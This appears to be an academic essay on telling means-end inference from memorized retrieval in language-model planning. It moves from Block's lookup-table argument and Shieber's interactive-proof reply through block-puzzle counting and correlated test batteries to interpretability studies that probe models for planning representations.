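Block accepted that his machine would be absurdly large, but he replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He supposed that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott later estimated that the machine would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries.

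A researcher testing a real agent only needs to know that this agent isn't such a machine. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right about logical possibility but argues that passing a test can still be overwhelming evidence.

His model is the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which a questioner tests a claim by asking random questions. Suppose someone claims that two large networks differ in structure. The questioner secretly picks one at random, scrambles its layout, shows the claimant the result and asks which network it was. If the networks differ, a claimant with enough computing power can always tell. If they have the same structure, the claimant can only guess, and the chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly is 1 in 1,024.

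Shieber applies the same reasoning to an ability. Suppose an agent can answer fewer than half of all possible questions. If the researcher picks *k* questions at random, the agent's chance of getting more than 75% right is less than

e^(−*k*/16).

That chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 questions. A high score on a random sample is therefore evidence about the questions that were not asked. To score that high, an agent that relies on a table would need stored answers to at least half of all possible questions.

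The number of possible questions quickly exceeds what any store could hold. Shieber very generously estimates the storage capacity of the universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁰ passages of 670 characters, which is more than 10²⁰⁰. A passage of that length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say, so no table could cover even a one-minute conversation.

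In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber added that the store must be close enough for its answers to arrive in time. This requirement shortens the limit to about 27 seconds. For a ball of storage one mile in radius that holds 10¹² bits per cubic centimeter, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his machine could fit inside a head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever matter is made of.

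His argument depends on the questioner choosing the questions at random and keeping them secret. If she asks only questions the agent has prepared for, the transcript looks just as good but proves nothing, and an outsider reading it can't tell that the agent was prepared. Planning problems that have been public for years don't meet the secrecy condition.

The agent must also have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. A language model that sends its planning problems to a conventional planner would be doing something similar.

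### Counting block problems

The idea that a machine would run out of memory is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which Descartes says that a machine would need a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He thought that, for all practical purposes, no machine could have enough of these arrangements for every situation in life. Block puzzles allow an exact version of this argument.

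To count the arrangements of *n* blocks, line them up in any order, cut the line into *k* stacks, and ignore the order of the stacks. The total is

Σ (*n*! / *k*!) × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1),

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to place the cuts and the sum runs over *k* from 1 to *n*. For three blocks, this gives the familiar 13 arrangements, 6 with one stack, 6 with two and 1 with three. If any arrangement can be the start and any can be the goal, the number of problems is the square of the number of arrangements.

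| Blocks | Arrangements | Pairs of start and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ |

The store can hold just the next move for each pair of current and goal arrangements, rather than a whole plan, because the agent can look up the new arrangement after each move. With ten blocks, a move consists of one of ten blocks and one of ten destinations, so it fits in one byte. The complete store would then take about 3,500 terabytes.

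Llama 3.1 405B, one of the language models tested on renamed problems, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 0.81 terabytes at two bytes each. The table is about 4,300 times larger. Even if the model stored nothing but block moves, it would cover only about one problem in 4,300, and the chance that it covered both of two randomly chosen problems would be about 1 in 18 million. Solving two random ten-block problems is therefore enough to rule out an exact table in a model of this size.

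### Smaller stores

This calculation rules out much less if the agent can adapt what it has stored. Suppose the store uses slots instead of block names. Ten blocks can form stacks in 42 combinations of heights, such as one stack of ten or two stacks of five. For each combination, the agent can rename the blocks so that every goal with those heights looks the same. The store would then need 42 × 58,941,091 entries, or about 2.5 billion. At one byte each, they would take up 0.3% of the storage in Llama 3.1 405B.

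Renaming alone shrinks the store by a factor of 1.4 million. McDermott describes a similar device for conversation. If the judge gives his name, an exact table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with a slot for the name needs only one. He excludes such devices from the argument because he thinks they would hardly reduce the 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries in his table, but for ten blocks a single device is enough.

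With 20 blocks, the same trick leaves about 2 × 10²³ entries, which would need about 250 billion times as much storage as the model. This fits Block's remark that memory-saving tricks "merely postpone" the explosion, but the remark applies only to methods that still store an answer for each case.

The general procedure of unstacking everything and then rebuilding avoids the explosion. For ten blocks, it takes at most 18 moves, nine to unstack and nine to build.

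| Method | Size for 10 blocks | Size for 20 blocks | Consults the rules for moves when choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ entries | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ entries | No |
| Table with slots for names | 2.5 × 10⁹ entries | 2 × 10²³ entries | No |
| Unstack everything, then rebuild | A few lines | The same few lines | No |
| Search through possible moves | A few lines and the rules | The same | Yes |

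Random problems with many blocks rule out the first two methods, but they don't distinguish between the last two. A researcher has to look for other differences, such as wasted moves or failure when the table has limited room.

### Universal plans

Researchers in robotics and planning had a similar dispute. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise on the way to a goal. If someone knocks over the robot's half-built block tower, the robot looks at where the blocks landed and continues from there without replanning.

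Schoppers wanted a program to derive the universal plan beforehand from descriptions of the robot's actions, and the robot would only retrieve the results of that inference. To an observer, the robot would seem to revise its plan after every setback, so recovery from interference is weak evidence that the robot infers as it acts. Giving the robot a different goal is a better test, because the universal plan covers every situation but only the goal it was prepared for.

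Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that universal plans would usually be too large. In a simple version of his counting argument, a situation consists of *n* facts, each true or false, and a robot has two possible actions. There are 2ⁿ situations and 2^(2ⁿ) ways of assigning an action to each of them. There are at most 2ᵇ programs of *b* bits, so most of these assignments need programs of about 2ⁿ bits, however they are encoded. With 60 facts, that is more than 10¹⁸ bits.

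But a robot needs only one assignment that achieves its goal, and that one may have a short description because the world is regular. The right move in a block puzzle depends on a few relations that are the same for every block. David Chapman made this kind of reply later in 1989 to Ginsberg, who had used the problem of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as an example of what universal plans couldn't handle. Chapman's program solved it without an enormous table.

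The counting argument therefore rules out tables but not short programs that exploit regularities. It also doesn't show whether such a program represents the regularities as facts about its actions or only behaves in accordance with them.

### Learning to add

Hector Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) draws a stronger conclusion from the size of the store. It responds to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Searle held that the man would still not understand Chinese if he memorized the book.

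Levesque replaces the Chinese in Searle's Chinese Room with a simpler task, adding twenty numbers of ten digits each. There are (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ such problems, so no book could list all the answers. A book short enough to memorize would have to give a method, such as adding the digits column by column and carrying. Anyone who had mastered that method would know how to add. Levesque concludes that nobody could produce the right behavior without the appropriate mental qualities.

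It is hard to say that the man in the example is merely reciting, because he has never seen the answers he gives, even if he carries out the method without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers.

The addition example doesn't transfer directly to block puzzles. The rules of addition never change, so knowing the method is enough. The block procedure fails when the table has limited room, and someone who has only memorized it can't work out a different plan, because it doesn't include the reasons for its steps.

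The argument is much stronger if the rules are part of the problem, as numbers are part of an addition problem. Suppose a researcher's program makes up planning problems with ten facts and five actions. For each action, each fact either is or isn't a precondition, and the action adds it, deletes it or leaves it alone. That gives six possibilities for each of the 50 combinations of action and fact, so there are 6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁸, sets of rules. Renaming the facts and actions can reduce this number by a factor of at most 10! × 5!, or about 440 million, which leaves more than 10³⁰ sets.

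No real agent can store a plan for every problem that can be built from ten true-or-false facts and random rules. If an agent solves most of a large random sample of these problems, it must derive its plans from their preconditions, effects and goals, because random rules have no familiar theme for it to recognize. The problems can still be easy to search, since ten facts allow only 1,024 states.

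With random rules, however, many goals are impossible or take a single action, so an agent could score well by choosing whichever action adds the goal fact and otherwise answering that there is no plan. The researcher should keep only problems on which shortcuts like this fail, such as those where the agent must undo part of the goal and restore it later.

### When does a compressed store infer?

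One response to these cases is that a small enough and general enough store is no longer a store of plans. An agent that covers a huge range of problems with little storage must leave out the individual plans and keep what generates them. Correct plans depend on what actions require and bring about, so an agent that compresses its plans far enough will end up representing those facts. On this view, which we can call the compression view, retrieval and inference differ in how much an agent can do relative to how much it stores.

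Simulations in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) both support and complicate this view. The simulated agent combines two neural networks. The first learned to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its choices close to the second's, and the second had to imitate the first in the simplest possible form. The agent learned to reach new goals faster than a version without the pressure toward simplicity, so compression helped it generalize.

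In another simulation, a cue indicated which of two places was the goal, and one place was the goal more often than the other. The complete agent could reach either. When the researchers removed the more complex network, the simplified agent always went to the more frequent goal. It had learned to ignore the cue, because following it added complexity and helped on only a minority of trials.

A compressed network can thus discard the goal, which is where means-end inference starts. This doesn't refute the compression view, because a network that never reaches the rarer goal doesn't cover all the problems. But small size is evidence of inference only if the agent succeeds on rare goals as well as common ones.

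The block procedure is a more serious difficulty because it covers every problem without consulting the rules for moving blocks. Even if the person who wrote it consulted them, an agent could arrive at the same procedure by trial and error. The compression view is therefore plausible only for tests in which the rules vary, where a short program can't rely on one fixed set of rules built into its steps.

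On the compression view, behavior can settle the question if the agent's size is limited. The researcher should draw problems at random from a range far too large to store, with varied rules and goals, and calculate the chance that a table within the size limit would do as well. This test is not purely behavioral. Block argues that anyone who adds a condition on storage or search has conceded that what happens inside the agent matters. But a language model's parameter count is much easier to find out than how the model uses its parameters, at least when the developer publishes the count.

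On the alternative, the mechanism view, an agent infers a plan only if internal states that represent the goal, the actions and their effects produce the plan. No list of outputs can show this, because different programs can produce the same list. For example, a program that searches and a table copied from its answers give the same plan for each of the 169 three-block problems.

Block extended the idea to a computer that predicts what a person would type by working out the path of every particle in her body. It has no table of replies, and its work need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, yet he suggested that it was arguably not thinking. He admitted that this part of his case was incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block later said it went too far. The example is less troubling for planning, because if the simulated person works out a plan, the computer goes through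 her steps from goal to action, and the plan depends on what she believes the actions do.

The mechanism view shouldn't set strict requirements on where a method came from. A model that memorized a search algorithm from a textbook still does means-end inference each time it runs the algorithm on new rules.

Any finite set of observations fits more than one explanation, in physics as much as in psychology, but that doesn't make all the explanations equally likely. A table with 10³⁰ entries would explain an agent's success on random rules, but nobody has one. The realistic alternatives are compact programs, and behavior can distinguish between them whenever they would give different answers to some problem.

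The mechanism view implies that researchers should specify which rival programs a test excludes and build the test around a problem those programs would fail. If the remaining candidates behave the same on every problem, only evidence about the system's internal workings can distinguish them. The mechanism and compression views would seldom disagree in practice about an agent that solves thousands of random problems with unfamiliar rules. They would disagree most about an agent that succeeds throughout a single domain with one compact procedure. The compression view may count that as inference, while the mechanism view requires evidence that the agent represents what its actions do.

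## How should the tests be combined, and what does looking inside the system add?

Each behavioral test rules out only some kinds of retrieval, so it makes sense to give an agent several. But four passes are not necessarily four independent pieces of evidence. A language model trained on many renamed and altered puzzles may pass all four tests by retrieving from that same material.

### Why four passes can be worth little more than one

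*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates how likely it is that an AI system is conscious, illustrates the problem with two newspapers that rely on the same wire report. Reading the second newspaper adds some evidence, but less than an independent report would.

Suppose an agent that infers its plans passes each of four tests 90% of the time, and an agent that retrieves them passes each 20% of the time. If the retriever's results on the four tests are independent, it passes all four only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time.

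Now suppose that the 20% is an average over two kinds of retriever. One in five has a rich store and passes each test 90% of the time, and the others pass 2.5% of the time. The average is still 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 20%, but the retrievers with the rich store pass all four tests as often as an agent that infers. Starting from even odds:

| Tests passed | P(inference) if retrievers' results are unrelated | P(inference) if one retriever in five has a rich store |
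|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 83% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 83% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |

Once an agent passes the first test, if it is a retriever, it almost certainly has the rich store, and the other three tests can't distinguish such a retriever from an agent that infers. Adding more tests like these can't raise the probability that the agent infers above 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%. Passing a fifth test that retrievers with the rich store pass only 10% of the time would raise it to 98%.

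Doctors face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns that multiplying the probabilities of the separate results is wrong when the tests depend on each other. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, suggests treating correlated pieces of evidence as one joint piece. Here that means using the 13% rate at which retrievers pass all four tests, instead of multiplying the separate 20% rates.

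Several tests have an advantage over one. *A defense of Columbo* compares one piece of evidence that favors guilt by ten billion to one with ten independent pieces that each favor it by ten to one. Both give the same odds, but the ten pieces are safer because any one piece may turn out to be invalid. A planning test can also be invalid, for example if its problems have leaked into a model's training data.

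To measure how much tests overlap, a researcher needs some agents whose method she already knows. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that in medicine, a reference standard that shows who has the disease makes this possible. Retrieval baselines can serve the same purpose for planning. If the baselines that pass the goal-change test also tend to pass the renaming test, the researcher should count the two tests as one. The check is imperfect because a language model's stored plans may differ from any baseline's.

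### A battery that crosses the changes

Changing the goal and the rules together excludes more kinds of retrieval than changing each separately. Suppose C is on A and B is beside them. The goal is either the usual tower, with A on B and B on C, or one with B on C and C on A. The table can hold either any number of stacks or only two.

| Goal (top to bottom) | Room on table | Correct answer | Gives usual plan every time | Has a stored plan for each goal | Same, but answers "no plan" after any new rule | Unstacks everything, then rebuilds |
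|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Unlimited | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| A, B, C | Two stacks | No plan exists | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| B, C, A | Unlimited | B onto C | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| B, C, A | Two stacks | B onto C | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

In the second row, C can't go to the table because A and B take up both places. One of them can free its place only by moving onto C, and then C can't move.

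None of the four retrievers gets every row right. Two of them get three rows right, so a total score would not distinguish them. The researcher should therefore compare the whole pattern of answers with the pattern each kind of agent would produce.

Depth is the third thing to vary, so each of the four problems would have a shallow and a deep version with plans of the same length, making eight versions in all. The researcher would replace the block puzzle with new problems with random names and unfamiliar rules. With 50 problems in each version, a pass rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so small differences between versions could be due to chance.

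Corrêa and colleagues already used several parts of such a battery, namely fresh problems, a program to check the plans, conventional planners for comparison and renamed versions. A full battery would add:

- Retrieval baselines. One would adapt the nearest stored plan, one would join fragments of plans, and one would apply a general procedure.
- Human controls. One group would start without practice and another would first learn the original problems.
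- Predictions fixed in advance. The researcher would write down the expected pass rate of each kind of agent on each version before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to explain a surprising failure as a lapse of attention and a surprising success as inference.
- Three categories of error. A wrong answer can reproduce the familiar plan (the usual three moves in the second row of the table), break a rule in some other way, or misunderstand the task.

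### Two planning abilities

Failures can also be correlated. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* analyzes language models' answers to ACPBench Hard, which has 130 questions on each of eight parts of planning. The main analysis had 27 "test-takers", each a combination of a model and a way of answering. The models were all open and had at most 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files.

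The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With one ability,

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

When a question draws on two abilities, strength in one may make up for weakness in the other, or the question may require both. The first case adds the abilities inside σ, and the second multiplies a separate probability for each ability. If a model's abilities are 2 and −2 and every difficulty is zero, it answers correctly 50% of the time in the first case but only about 10% of the time in the second.

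The researchers compared versions with one to four abilities. The version with two abilities, both necessary, scored best on two standard measures that reward fit and penalize complexity. It predicted 86.1% of the answers left out of the fitting, a modest gain over the 84.7% predicted with one ability. Versions with three or four abilities did very slightly better still.

They call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers judging whether an action is possible and what state follows. The second, structural enumeration, covers working out which facts and actions are reachable and which facts every plan must make true at some point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration.

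To test this interpretation, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of everything reachable in each problem. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 55% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, its accuracy was 35%, mostly because the programs described the problem incorrectly.

The researchers had fixed their predictions before these experiments, and some of the predictions were wrong. They expected accuracy to rise steadily as the list grew, but a partial list lowered it to 37%, probably because the model treated facts missing from the list as unreachable.

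Models asked to identify an action that could never become possible were right 69% of the time when choosing from multiple-choice options, but less than 3% of the time when they had to produce one themselves. A test that supplies candidate answers can therefore make a model look much better at planning than it is.

A single "can it plan" score hides these differences. Two models could have the same average even though one is better at checking steps and the other at finding what is reachable. An agent that is poor at enumeration may miss the impossible problem in the block table even if it tries to infer its plans, and it may fail several other tests for the same reason.

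But neither ability is the same as inference. The analysis groups questions by which test-takers get them right, and a model could learn to predict the next state in familiar domains without deriving it. The sample of 27 is small and excludes the largest commercial models. The benchmark's division of planning into eight parts may also have shaped the two groups.

They also used a probe, a small trained program, to predict whether a candidate answer was valid from the Qwen models' activations, the numbers the models compute while processing text. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. So a model can fail a behavioral test even though its activations contain information that would have helped it pass.

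### Choosing a word in advance

Most studies of planning inside language models test whether a model selects a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. They found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before the model started the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

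Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this finding into a definition. They work with features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognizable word or idea. A model is planning for a later token if some feature meets two conditions:

1. Future-token encoding. The feature raises the probability of that later token.
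2. Precursor influence. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvised on the carrot couplet. It ended its line with "habit", but no feature met both conditions.

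The researchers then took 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they left the other 36 unclassified. In some of the unclassified cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, and in others, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense. The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On some of the planned tasks, it was planning toward the wrong token.

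One task asked for the *n*th tetrahedral number, which is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) / 6. As the model wrote the first parenthesis, a feature already encoded the 2 in the last factor. Suppressing that feature made the model write a faulty recursive program instead. This meets the definition of planning, but the formula is in many textbooks and the model very probably recalled it. The definition doesn't test whether the model derived the steps from what they accomplish, as means-end inference requires.

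Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used simpler methods on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

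The researchers also removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what remained. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading toward it. They found this in every model they tested and concluded that implicit planning is universal.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises, but the two studies measured different things. One tested for a feature that encodes a particular future word, and the other for any influence of the intended rhyme on the words before it. In most of the 23 models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Steering may therefore have changed the sound the model had to rhyme with, which is closer to changing its goal than its plan.

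*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation as planning only if it causally affects both the later word and the words before it. The larger Qwen-3 models it tested represented a word such as "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a", but even these seldom planned far ahead in couplets. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models generate lists of random heights and tried to predict later numbers from earlier activations. The predictions quickly weakened for numbers further ahead, so a plan that a researcher decodes early may not be the one the model ends up following.

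### Testing an agent's behavior and its internal map together

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B moved toward a goal through fully visible grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and the researchers compared each move with the best available one.

The agent chose worse moves as grids grew larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against the agent having stored particular layouts, although these changes wouldn't affect a habit of moving toward the goal either.

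A useless key had more effect. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test with the door alone would have missed that the agent was drawn to the key even when getting it was not a subgoal.

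They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes labeled about 70% of squares correctly. They located the agent and the goal approximately but identified walls poorly. About 83% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with 87% on the real grid.

Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many errors came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An agent that fails a behavioral test could therefore still be making means-end inferences, since a good inference from a wrong map can produce a bad move. But when a goal lies diagonally across open squares, two of the four directions are equally good, so a mistaken move will often fit an inaccurate map by chance.

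Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Guessing at random among four directions would give 25% and 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak comparison because routes tend to continue in one direction, and a probe that detected only the goal's rough location would also beat it. After the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more moves.

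Finding a plan with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates representations compatible with planning, which probes can find, from those that influence the output, which researchers can identify only by changing them. In the grid study, changing activations in a single layer did not change the agent's moves. Changing all layers at once did, but only at certain places in the text, and such a broad change shows little about which representations matter. The four-in-a-row study intervened similarly on text instead of activations, by removing paragraphs from the model's written reasoning.

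### A decoded plan may be a recalled plan

A representation that controls behavior may still have come from memory. A person who remembers a recipe also has the next steps in mind before she takes them, and would cook differently if she forgot one. Both inference and retrieval would therefore produce a plan that exists early and guides later actions. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how the plan was formed.

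Using evidence from inside the system requires a prior account of what counts as inference, such as the mechanism view. The block table suggests an experiment. Suppose the goal is A on B on C, the table has room for two stacks, and the model correctly answers that there is no plan. The researcher then replaces the model's internal record of the table's size with the record from a prompt with unlimited room. The answer should change to the usual three moves. If the goal is B on C on A, the same replacement should not change the answer, which is to move B onto C.

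An agent with a stored answer for each combination of goal and table size would pass this too, so the account must also specify the intermediate steps, such as that C has to go on the table and needs a free place there. If the researcher alters the agent's record of whether there is a free place, but leaves the goal and the stated table size alone, the answer should change if the agent derives it through that step, but not if the agent looks it up from the goal and table size.

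The researcher should choose these steps before looking inside the model. A network has many thousands of features, so someone who searches them without choosing the steps first will probably find a few that resemble the steps of a derivation.
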